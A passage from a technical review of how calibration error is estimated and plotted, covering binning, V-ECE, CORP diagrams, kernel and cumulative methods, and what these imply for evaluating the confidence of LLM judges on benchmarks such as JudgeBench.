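5. If the average is negative, replace it with 0.

For the judge that reports 0.62 when only 42% of the answers are correct, if the map lowers the report, each wrong answer contributes +0.62 and each correct one −0.38. The average is 0.58 × 0.62 − 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.20, which is the true gap. A map that wrongly raised the report would give −0.20.

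The size of the change does not matter. Lowering the report to 0.60 gives the same 0.20 as lowering it to 0.42, although it improves the Brier score by only 0.0076 instead of 0.04. Absolute error is therefore easier to estimate than squared error, because the map only has to move each report in the right direction. Mistakes in direction are most likely where the gap is small, and there they have little effect on the estimate.

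Step 5 slightly weakens the guarantee. Calibration error cannot be negative, so replacing a negative estimate with 0 always brings it closer to the true error. But it also raises the average estimate, which can then exceed the true error when the judge is nearly calibrated.

Any estimator of calibration error is biased in some cases. For a judge that always reports 0.5, the calibration error is $|q-0.5|$, where $q$ is the true probability of the outcome. This function has a corner at $q=0.5$. The expected value of any estimator on $n$ cases is a polynomial in $q$, which has no corners, so it cannot equal $|q-0.5|$ for every $q$.

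By default, V-ECE fits its map with temperature scaling and then corrects the remaining errors with up to 100 small decision trees. This method was chosen by comparing held-out estimates on about 300 real classifiers. Since each estimate is a lower bound in expectation, a higher average means the map detects more of the error. However, an evaluator should not choose the map with the highest estimate on a single test, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

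### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

V-ECE can also split the absolute error into overconfidence and underconfidence. A judge is overconfident at a report if the outcome it favours is less common than the report implies, and underconfident if that outcome is more common. For example, a judge that gives 0.2 to claims that are true 30% of the time is overconfident, because it favours "false" with 80% confidence but is right only 70% of the time.

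To split the estimate into overconfidence and underconfidence, the evaluator uses the same map and recorded values. A case counts towards overconfidence if the map moves the report towards 0.5 or past it, and towards underconfidence if the map moves it further from 0.5. The evaluator sums the recorded values in each group and divides each sum by the total number of cases. The two parts add up to the whole estimate, and each is a lower bound in expectation.

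Splitting calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence gives more information than a signed average, which would be 0 for a judge with large but equal errors in both directions. In simulations with a known calibration curve, V-ECE measured no underconfidence in a judge that was only overconfident, and it split the error evenly for a judge with equal amounts of both.

### Kernel density estimators

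A more direct method is to estimate the calibration curve and measure its distance from the reports. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, estimate the curve at each report from the outcomes of all the other cases, giving more weight to cases with similar reports:

$$\hat q(f_j)=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}K(f_j,f_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i\ne j}K(f_j,f_i)}.$$

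The calibration error is then the average of $|\hat q(f_j)-f_j|$. The kernel $K$ is a Beta distribution, which suits probabilities because it stays between 0 and 1. For a list of probabilities over several options, the kernel is a Dirichlet distribution. The evaluator must still choose a bandwidth, which determines how quickly the weights fall as reports move apart. The computation covers every pair of cases.

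The kernel estimate is most attractive when there are many options, because the number of bins needed to cover all possible lists of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of options. In a simulation with four and eight options, the kernel estimate converged to the true error, while binned estimates were still poor with 20,000 cases.

But noise in the estimated curve adds to the distance, so this method is biased upward, as ECE is. Leaving out case $j$ when estimating the curve at $f_j$ does not prevent this bias, because the estimate is still noisy.

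### A benchmark with known errors

*V-ECE* compared these approaches on 176 binary and 168 multi-class classifiers, trained on data such as census records and electricity prices. To know the true errors, the benchmark used artificial outcomes:

1. A separate model, TabICLv2, learned the relationship between each classifier's reports and the real outcomes, using up to 10,000 cases.
2. The benchmark treated the fitted relationship as the true calibration curve.
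3. It drew new outcomes from this curve for a test set of 915 to 10,177 other cases, three times for each classifier.
4. Each estimator used only the reports and the new outcomes.

The median true absolute error was 0.012 for the binary classifiers and 0.057 for the multi-class ones, where the error is the sum of the gaps for all the classes.

For binary absolute error, most estimators that fitted and scored on the same cases overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the draws. The versions of V-ECE, which differ in their recalibration map, overestimated it on 13 to 34%. The default version was usually too low, with a median estimate of 84% of the true error. For binary squared error the median was only 37%, as expected, because the exact size of each gap is hard to find.

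However, ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with default V-ECE on binary absolute error. V-ECE with Beta calibration, a three-parameter map, was slightly but significantly better than the default. An evaluator with one probability per case and a thousand or more cases may therefore gain little accuracy by replacing equal-mass bins with V-ECE's trees. The two methods tend to err in opposite directions, so reporting both would be informative.

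Estimators that overestimate calibration error can also be better for comparing classifiers. When the benchmark ranked the eight classifiers trained on each binary data set by absolute error, methods that fitted and scored on the same cases, including SmoothECE, gave more accurate rankings than V-ECE. If the noise raises every classifier's score by a similar amount, the ranking does not change.

V-ECE had a much clearer advantage with more than two classes. It was the most accurate of five estimators on all three versions of the error and was too high on only 5 to 10% of draws, compared with 99% for the kernel density estimator. Using the same kernel curve as a recalibration map and scoring it by excess risk removed the overestimation, but the median estimate of the absolute error fell to half the true value.

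These results depend on how well TabICLv2 reproduces real miscalibration. Its fitted curves contain noise, which may make them rougher and harder to estimate than real ones. Many of the binary classifiers were well calibrated, so the results are less informative about badly overconfident judges. The benchmark did not test rankECE or include any LLM judges, whose reports often take only a few values and whose test sets may contain only a few hundred cases.

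## How should a reliability diagram be drawn and read?

A reliability diagram shows which reports are wrong and in which direction, which calibration error cannot show because it is a single number. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, as for ECE, and plots one point per bin, with the average report on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated judge's points lie near the diagonal. Błasiok and Nakkiran trace the idea to tables of rain forecasts from 1920, which already used bins.

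### Patterns in the curve

When each reported probability is the judge's confidence in its chosen verdict, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. *CALIBER* reads its diagrams this way. If verdicts reported at 0.90 confidence are right 75% of the time, their point lies 0.15 below the diagonal.

When a judge reports the probability of a fixed event, overconfidence makes its reports too extreme in both directions. Events it rates at 0.1 might happen 25% of the time, and events it rates at 0.9 only 75%. The curve is then flatter than the diagonal, starting above it and ending below it. An underconfident judge's curve is steeper than the diagonal.

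A curve that stays on one side of the diagonal means the reports are too high or too low throughout. One cause is a shifted base rate. Suppose a judge is calibrated on claims of which half are true, and is then used on a new set in which only one claim in five is true, though true claims and false claims each look the same as before. The odds of truth at each report fall to a quarter of what they were. Reports of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 now correspond to frequencies of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.50, so the curve bows below the diagonal, and the gap is largest at a report of about 0.67.

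### Bins and case counts

These patterns can appear or disappear when the bins change. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Diagrams with equal-mass bins were also unstable in their examples, typically because of tied forecasts.

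A diagram can also mislead because every point looks equally important. For example, 950 of 1,000 verdicts might fall in the top bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, while the other 50 fall in five lower bins, ten in each. Chance alone gives each lower point a standard deviation of up to about 0.16, so the left side zigzags. The top bin's gap of 0.05 is hard to see, but it contributes 0.0475 to ECE. Five lower points that were each 0.20 off the diagonal would together contribute only 0.01.

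Evaluators therefore usually draw a histogram of the reports under the curve. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* puts the counts on a logarithmic axis, which keeps small bins visible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of calibration in LLMs, overlays separate histograms for correct and incorrect answers, so a reader can see how well confidence separates the two. It also marks the average confidence and average accuracy with a cross. The cross's vertical offset from the diagonal is the signed average gap.

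Another option is to leave out small bins. *CALIBER* omits bins with fewer than ten cases. It also leaves one method out of some diagrams because that method's confidences all fall into one or two bins, too few to form a curve.

### Consistency bands and confidence bands

Even a calibrated judge's points scatter around the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed marking how much scatter to expect. The evaluator repeatedly simulates outcomes from the judge's probabilities, as for the reference value of ECE, and records the frequency in each bin. The consistency band for a bin is the range that holds, say, the middle 90% of its simulated frequencies.

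A confidence band surrounds the observed frequency instead of the diagonal, and it gives the true frequencies compatible with the data. The table shows both kinds of band for the judge with 100 verdicts, using a normal approximation for the confidence intervals.

| Report | Verdicts | 90% consistency band | Observed frequency | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 0.825 to 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
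| 0.70 | 40 | 0.575 to 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.83 |

The frequency at 0.90 is outside its consistency band, so it would be unusual for a calibrated judge. The frequency at 0.55 is inside its band, but this is not evidence that the judge is calibrated there. The confidence interval at 0.55 extends up to 0.83, so the true frequency could be that high.

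Both kinds of band usually apply to one point at a time, so a calibrated judge with ten bins has about a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside a 90% consistency band. The simulation also treats the outcomes as independent. If an LLM judge tends to be right or wrong about several related answers together, its points will scatter more than the band allows for.

### CORP diagrams

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan replace the evaluator's bins with bins that the data determine. They assume that the true frequency never falls as the report rises, and they fit the best non-decreasing curve with an old procedure called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

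1. Sort the cases by report. Each distinct report starts as its own block, and the block's value is the observed frequency of the outcome.
2. If a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and use their combined frequency as the new value.
3. Repeat until the values never fall from one block to the next.

The CORP diagram plots these values against the original reports and joins them with straight lines. Merged reports form a horizontal segment. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a reader can treat each horizontal segment as a bin whose height is the observed frequency inside it.

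In an example with four predictions, the outcomes at 0.4 and 0.6 are 1 and 0. The algorithm merges them because the outcome falls as the prediction rises.

| Report | Outcome | Fitted value | Squared error, report | Squared error, fitted value | Squared error, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
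| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The three averages split the Brier score into three parts. Miscalibration is the improvement from replacing the reports with the fitted values, discrimination is the improvement of the fitted values over the base rate, and uncertainty is the score of the base rate:

$$0.2=\underbrace{(0.2-0.125)}_{\text{miscalibration } 0.075}-\underbrace{(0.25-0.125)}_{\text{discrimination } 0.125}+\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

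The same subtraction works for any proper score. The first two parts are never negative, and the parts always add up exactly. For the Brier score, they equal Murphy's three terms if the observed frequencies already rise with the reports.

For the forecasts at Niamey, the parts explain why some methods did better than others:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
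|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-model ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble is a set of 52 weather forecasts from a leading European centre, yet it scored worse than the base rate because it mostly overstated the chance of rain. Its CORP curve shows this, with forecasts from 0.40 to 0.81 forming one horizontal segment at 0.48 and those from 0.17 to 0.38 forming another at 0.125. The other two forecasts are about equally well calibrated, but the statistical model is much better at telling wet days from dry ones.

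### What the non-decreasing curve costs

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated the calibration curve more accurately than binning did at every sample size. But the forecasts in their main comparison were calibrated, so CORP's assumption that the curve never decreases was true.

When the true frequency falls as the reported probability rises, a CORP diagram hides part of the error. For the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68 when the true frequencies are 0.88 and 0.42, CORP draws a single horizontal segment at 0.65 and gives a miscalibration of 0.015 instead of 0.068. It also gives a discrimination of 0, although the reports separate the two groups of answers well. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that such violations always produce horizontal segments. But a segment can also appear by chance, or because the judge cannot distinguish the cases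 in it, so a long one is a reason to look at the same data in bins.

A second drawback is overfitting, because the same outcomes determine the curve and the score. In the example with four predictions, miscalibration was 0.075. If the reports 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 were all exactly right, the average miscalibration over all possible outcomes would be about 0.143, so 0.075 is no evidence against this judge. The outcomes already simulated for the consistency band also provide a reference value for miscalibration.

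The bias shrinks slowly with more data. If reports are continuous, the typical error of the curve falls with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. If the judge uses only a few values, halving it takes only four times as many.

### A band for the whole curve

Confidence bands around a CORP curve are harder to justify than consistency bands. The CORP software creates them by resampling, and they had roughly the right coverage in simulations. But Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, point out that resampling is unreliable in theory for non-decreasing fits, even with unlimited data. They construct a band that, at any sample size, contains the entire true curve with at least a chosen probability, provided the curve never falls. If the band's lower limit rises above its upper limit,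 the evaluator can reject the assumption that the curve never falls.

Such a band can also show that a judge is good enough. If the whole band lies within 0.02 of the diagonal, an evaluator can conclude that the judge is off by at most 0.02 everywhere. An ordinary test cannot support this conclusion, because failing to find miscalibration may just mean that the sample was small. With very large samples, an ordinary test can reject calibration even when the errors are slight. For predictions of low birth weight, a standard test clearly rejected calibration, but the band contained the diagonal throughout and showed that any error among the small probabilities, which mattered most, was slight. The band needs at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow.

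The calibration belt, common in medical statistics, is a confidence band around a fitted polynomial. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives an example in which the 95% belt for an outside sample lies below the diagonal for all reports above 0.42, so the model overestimates the higher risks. The belt is reliable only if the polynomial fits the true calibration curve well. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues tested an existing band that assumes a particular form of curve, and it had the wrong coverage in almost all of their simulations.

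### Smoothed diagrams

Błasiok and Nakkiran draw the curve as a weighted average of outcomes, in which cases with nearby reports count more. The line is thicker where there are more predictions, and a shaded region shows the uncertainty estimated by resampling. The curve can fall as well as rise, so it suits judges that violate CORP's assumption. Its bandwidth is the SmoothECE value, and the distance between the curve and the diagonal roughly equals that value.

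Smoothing can still hide errors at neighbouring reports. For the judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68 when the true frequencies are 0.42 and 0.88, the bandwidth is about 0.068. The smoothed curve's values at those two reports are about 0.61 and 0.69, so the judge looks almost calibrated, although each report is off by 0.20. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* instead fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 for every model. This makes the curves easier to compare, but their distance from the diagonal no longer matches SmoothECE.

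*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that these diagrams don't show how informative the reports are. In its tests, the diagrams revealed a recalibration method that was uninformative by design, but made it hard to choose between histogram binning and isotonic regression. CORP's discrimination term supplies some of the missing information.

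### Plots of cumulative differences

*Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) proposed a diagram with neither bins nor a bandwidth, which Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues later developed into a pair of calibration measures. The evaluator sorts the cases by report, breaking ties at random, and plots the running total of the residuals,

$$C_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-f_i),$$

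against $k/n$, the share of cases so far. Between any two points on the plot, the slope is the average residual of the cases in between. A flat stretch means good calibration, a falling one means that the reports are too high, and a rising one that they are too low. The height of the curve at a single point does not matter for this reading.

For the 100 verdicts, the plot rises from 0 to 0.02 over the 20 verdicts at 0.55, a slope of 0.10. It then stays level on average over the 40 verdicts at 0.70 and falls to −0.04 over the 40 at 0.90, a slope of −0.15. Because each verdict takes up the same width, the plot needs no separate histogram.

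Two numbers summarise it: the largest distance from 0 (ECCE-MAD) and the range from the lowest point to the highest (ECCE-R). Here they are at least 0.04 and 0.06, and random variation within each group may add a little. The range is also the largest total residual over any stretch of reports, so apart from ties it is the sample version of cutoff calibration error.

A calibrated judge's plot also wanders, which readers can easily mistake for a trend. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final point under perfect calibration, the two measures average about $1.25\sigma$ and $1.60\sigma$ in large samples. For the 100 verdicts, $\sigma$ is 0.041, so these averages are about 0.05 and 0.07. The observed values are unremarkable for a calibrated judge, which agrees with the earlier ECE test.

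The cumulative plot works well in some cases where bins fail. The judge that reports 0.62 and 0.68, whose errors cancel in a ten-bin diagram, produces a deep V with slopes of −0.20 and +0.20. On 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues found that only the cumulative plot conveniently showed that the third of predictions with confidence of at least 0.97 were well calibrated. The largest distance from 0 was only 0.033, but this was 112 times $\sigma$. With so much data, a statistically significant error can still be small.

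Cumulative measures don't require a choice of bin width, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that they avoid the trade-off between noise and detail that comes with bins. But errors that change sign quickly still cancel in the running total. For the judge whose errors of 0.20 alternate over 25 cycles, the true range of the running total is only about 0.004. On 10,000 cases, a calibrated judge's range would average about 0.0075 from chance alone, so the plot would look flat apart from chance variation, though rankECE would detect the error.

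### Opposite errors in two groups

A pooled diagram can be accurate and still hide large errors. Suppose an LLM judge grades equal numbers of math answers and essays, and uses three confidence levels equally often in both groups.

| Report | True frequency, mathematics | True frequency, essays | True frequency, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
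| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Every pooled point is on the diagonal, but the judge is underconfident by 0.15 on mathematics and overconfident by 0.15 on essays. Narrower bins, smoothing, CORP or more data would not reveal these errors, because the judge is calibrated on the mixture. Someone who uses it only for essays will get probabilities that are 15 points too high.

Drawing a separate diagram for each group solves this problem. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) offers a cumulative version that compares a group's outcomes with those of everyone else who has similar scores. In the example, replacing each report with the frequency for its group would lower the Brier score by 0.0225, because the judge ignores information in the question type.

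*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* found a real case in Laya, a model that chooses among options supplied by the user. On 1,065 synthetic questions, Laya's pooled ECE was 0.073, but its average ECE over four groups of questions was 0.143, the figure used in the earlier comparison of binning rules. With twelve options, its average confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy was 0.72. With three to five options, it was underconfident by about 0.05.

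A single temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. A separate temperature for each group lowered the average ECE across groups to 0.073. With the same confidences and a target error rate of 10%, Laya could answer 6.9% of the questions using one confidence cut-off and 45.4% using a separate cut-off for each group.

Smaller groups make ECE noisy again. One of Laya's groups had only 25 questions, and a calibrated model could reach an ECE of 0.20 on it by chance. Only the two largest of the four groups were clearly miscalibrated, so part of the average of 0.143 is noise.

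The relevant groups are not always known in advance. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) train a small network to place inputs with similar residuals close together, then average the residuals of neighbouring inputs. In a simulation with three hidden clusters, these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, although the model looked nearly calibrated in the pooled diagram.

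They then applied the method to 12 LLMs on four data sets. In one test, Qwen3-8B predicted which of two responses a person would prefer. The pooled diagram showed moderate miscalibration, but the discovered groups had much larger errors in opposite directions. The data set's own division into "helpful" and "harmless" examples did not reveal these errors. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and data set, SmoothECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two discovered groups than overall, and that group held 41% of the test cases on average. A search like this could find apparent groups in noise, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the errors on cases not used in the search. All 12 LLMs were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to the LLM judges people use.

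## What do these flaws change in the evaluation of LLM judges?

Before measuring an LLM judge's calibration, an evaluator has to decide how to get a probability from the judge and what counts as a correct verdict. Either decision can change the measured error more than the choice of bins does.

### Four ways to get a probability

The most direct way to get a probability from a judge is to ask for a number. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, show each judge a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and ask how correct that answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. They then treat the number as the probability that the answer is correct, which is not quite the same thing. A judge that gives 0.5 to a half-right answer has followed the instruction, but its number looks too high if the answer counts as wrong. Some judges also fail to give a number. Gemma-2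 gave none for 21% of the answers, and Afrin and Shihab recorded 0.5 each time. The overall failure rate ranged from 2% to 11% across three wordings of the same request.

When a judge chooses between responses A and B, an evaluator with access to the model's token scores (logits) can use them to calculate the probability of each choice. If the logit for "A" is 3 higher than the logit for "B", the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95.

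Repeated sampling needs no such access. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge the same question ten times with some randomness, takes the majority verdict, and uses its share of the ten answers as the confidence. In a two-way choice, the confidence can only be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1, and these values all lie on the edges of ten equal-width bins. This confidence also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a judge that makes the same mistake ten times has a confidence of 1.

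Some judges give grades instead of probabilities. In Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, the judge grades two responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The average difference between the grades, taken over both orders of presentation, is the score gap $s$. A recalibration map turns it into the probability that a person would prefer the first response:

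$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}.$$

Kargi and Salinas choose $\beta$ to fit human votes. For the judge Qwen3-32B, $\beta$ is 0.50, so a two-point lead gives a probability of 0.73. With $\beta = 1$, the same lead would give 0.88, and the judge's ECE would be 0.14 instead of 0.03.

### What counts as a correct verdict

Afrin and Shihab check code by running it against tests, and mathematical answers by comparing the final number with a reference. Tian and colleagues use JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, one objectively correct and the other containing a subtle mistake. Kargi and Salinas use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two models.

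A vote records which response someone prefers, so it supports a different claim from a test result. If 70% of people would prefer response A, a judge is right to give a 0.70 probability that the next vote goes to A. Disagreement between voters therefore doesn't bias the measured calibration error, although it limits how good the judge's Brier score can be. But if the judge's probability is meant to be the chance that A is more accurate, each vote for a persuasive wrong answer is an error in the reference labels.

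Kargi and Salinas's calibration analysis leaves out ties, which human voters declared in about 40% of the comparisons in the main data set. A probability of 0.80 therefore means that A wins 80% of the comparisons in which the voter picks a side. If ties make up 40% of all comparisons given that probability, A wins only 48% of the total.

### Errors in the reference labels

Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated, but 10% of the reference labels are wrong at random. If a fraction $q$ of the verdicts at some report are right, the labels will show

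$$0.9\,q+0.1\,(1-q).$$

| Reported confidence | True frequency | Frequency according to the labels | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

If the judge uses the three values equally often, its ECE is about 0.057 even with unlimited data, and it looks overconfident. Another judge that reported 0.86 when it was right 95% of the time would look perfectly calibrated. More cases or better bins don't help, because the error is in the labels. If the evaluator knows the label error rate $e$ and the errors are random, the true frequency is $(f-e)/(1-2e)$, where $f$ is the observed frequency.

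Label errors that the judge shares can instead hide its overconfidence. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.90 to each of 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. If the reference labels also mark 10 of the 20 wrong answers as correct, the observed frequency is 0.90 and the judge appears calibrated. This can happen when another LLM supplies the labels.

Afrin and Shihab's summaries show how large label errors can be. Afrin and Shihab labelled each summary by its word overlap with a reference, except in borderline cases, about 65% of the total, where a small LLM decided. That LLM was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the same family and size as the main model that wrote the answers. When they relabelled every summary by word overlap alone, only 32.5% of the labels stayed the same, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong about a third or more of the summaries. They therefore treat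 this domain, and one other with similar labels, as secondary.

### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier on JudgeBench. They compared stated confidence with repeated sampling for all 14, and also with token probabilities for eight. The table shows half of the models. Accuracy and Brier scores are for stated confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, tokens |
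|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.13 | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.118 | 0.130 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.24 | 0.180 | 0.345 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.29 | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.40 | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 0.26 | 0.305 | 0.144 | |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.71 | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

The flaws of ECE don't change the main conclusion that most of these judges were badly overconfident. On 350 pairs with ten equal-mass bins, a calibrated judge would get an ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.07 by chance, far below most of these figures. Changing the bins also makes little difference, since ECE and its adaptive version differ by at most 0.013 for every model. The Brier scores support the same conclusion, since ten of the 14 models did worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 0.5.

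The size of the overconfidence is less certain. Tian and colleagues don't explain the 20% accuracy, which is surprising because guessing between two responses should give 50%. Perhaps a verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the correct response in both orders. Independent guesses would then give an accuracy of 25%, and part of the apparent overconfidence would come from the stricter definition of a correct verdict.

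JudgeBench is also deliberately hard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of LLMs answering questions, found that the models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The same judges might therefore look much better calibrated on routine comparisons.

The ranking of the top judges depends on the measure. Qwen3-235B's ECE is 0.003 lower than DeepSeek-R1's, but this difference is much smaller than the noise. DeepSeek-R1 does better on adaptive ECE, maximum calibration error, the Brier score and the log score.

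Replacing DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence with confidence from repeated sampling also improves some measures and worsens others. ECE falls from 0.121 to 0.072 and the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.108, but maximum calibration error rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the log score worsens from 0.42 to 0.83. Maximum calibration error can depend on a single sparse bin. When all ten samples agree on a wrong verdict, the confidence is 1 and the log score is infinite unless the evaluator limits it. The published log scores are finite, so they probably depend on such a limit. Accuracy also rises from 77% to 85%, so part of the improvement in ECE and the Brier score comes from better verdicts.

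### A score that rewards overconfidence

Tian and colleagues object that ECE ignores the extreme confidences on which people act. They propose the TH-Score, which looks only at verdicts with a confidence above 0.9 or below 0.1:

$$\text{TH-Score}=\bigl(e^{\,a-0.5}-1\bigr)\times c,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of these verdicts and $c$ is their share of all verdicts. Higher is better.

The TH-Score is useful for measuring how many verdicts a system could accept automatically and how accurate they would be, but it is a poor test for overconfidence. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to 40% of its verdicts and 0.70 to the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. Its TH-Score is $(e^{0.45}-1)\times 0.4$, or 0.23. If it reports 0.95 for everything instead, its accuracy in the top range falls to 80%, but the range now covers all its verdicts, so its TH-Score rises to 0.35, while its ECE rises from 0 to 0.15.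 The TH-Score also penalises a judge for being wrong when its confidence is below 0.1, although a calibrated judge would usually be wrong there.

The published values are about half of what the formula gives. One table also lists Qwen3-235B at 17.52 and DeepSeek-R1 at 14.59, while in another the two scores are swapped.

To reduce overconfidence, Tian and colleagues have one LLM read the verdicts and explanations of several others before deciding. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77% to 86%, ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064, and the Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.12. The lower Brier score supports the improvement without relying on bins. But the result depends on which model makes the final decision. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 50% and ECE rose to 0.441.

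### Stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two ways of getting the probability that response A is better than response B. One asked the judge to state it, and the other used token probabilities. On 490 pairs, the average calibration error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These are the figures behind the averages:

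| Range | Stated: mean report | Stated: A wins | Stated: gap | Tokens: mean report | Tokens: A wins | Tokens: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

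Neither average is an ECE in the usual sense, because both weight every bin equally, however many pairs it holds. Landesberg gives no counts but reports that most token probabilities fell below 0.2 or above 0.8. The gaps in those two bins are 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably raise the token figure above 0.27. The weighted figure for stated probabilities could be from 0.05 to 0.23.

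These limits are enough to check which kind of probability has the lower error. If more than two thirds of the token probabilities lie in the two outer bins, their weighted error is above 0.23, which is more than the error of the stated probabilities could be under any weighting. The stated probabilities would therefore probably still have the lower error with proper weighting, but the claim that they are 2.3 times better is not reliable. An average bin would hold 98 pairs, so its observed frequency would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the sparse middle bins for token probabilities could be far noisier. With only five bins, errors can also cancel within each bin.

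The observed frequencies are a second reason to prefer stated probabilities. They range from 0.12 to 0.76 for stated probabilities, but only from 0.31 to 0.61 between the two outer token bins. If the stated probabilities were spread evenly over the five bins and the token probabilities evenly over the two outer ones, resolution would be about 0.043 for stated probabilities and 0.023 for token probabilities. Recalibration could map the token reports of 0.03 and 0.98 to 0.31 and 0.61, but it couldn't remove this difference in resolution.

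Tian and colleagues also found that stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three methods for six of the eight models with token probabilities. The exceptions were DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Nemo, so an evaluator can't assume that asking a judge for its confidence is always better. ECE alone also can't show which method is best, because in the study by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score.

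### Moving a recalibration map to another task

A badly calibrated judge can still be useful after recalibration, but fitting the recalibration map requires labelled cases. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a map fitted on one kind of task works on another. They used eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and general knowledge, with 40 answers in each. The main experiment tested eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each was tested on all 56 ordered pairs of different domains, which gave 448 transfers across the eight judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56, and repeating the main experiment with answers from a different model added 448, for a total of 1,176.

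Each transfer used a map fitted on 24 answers from the source domain and tested on 24 answers from the target domain. The other 16 target answers were available for fitting a map directly on the target. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the map gave a worse Brier score than the unadjusted reports.

They compared several maps. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of each report by one fitted number, as temperature scaling in effect does, and then adds another. These are the main results for the 448 transfers in the first experiment:

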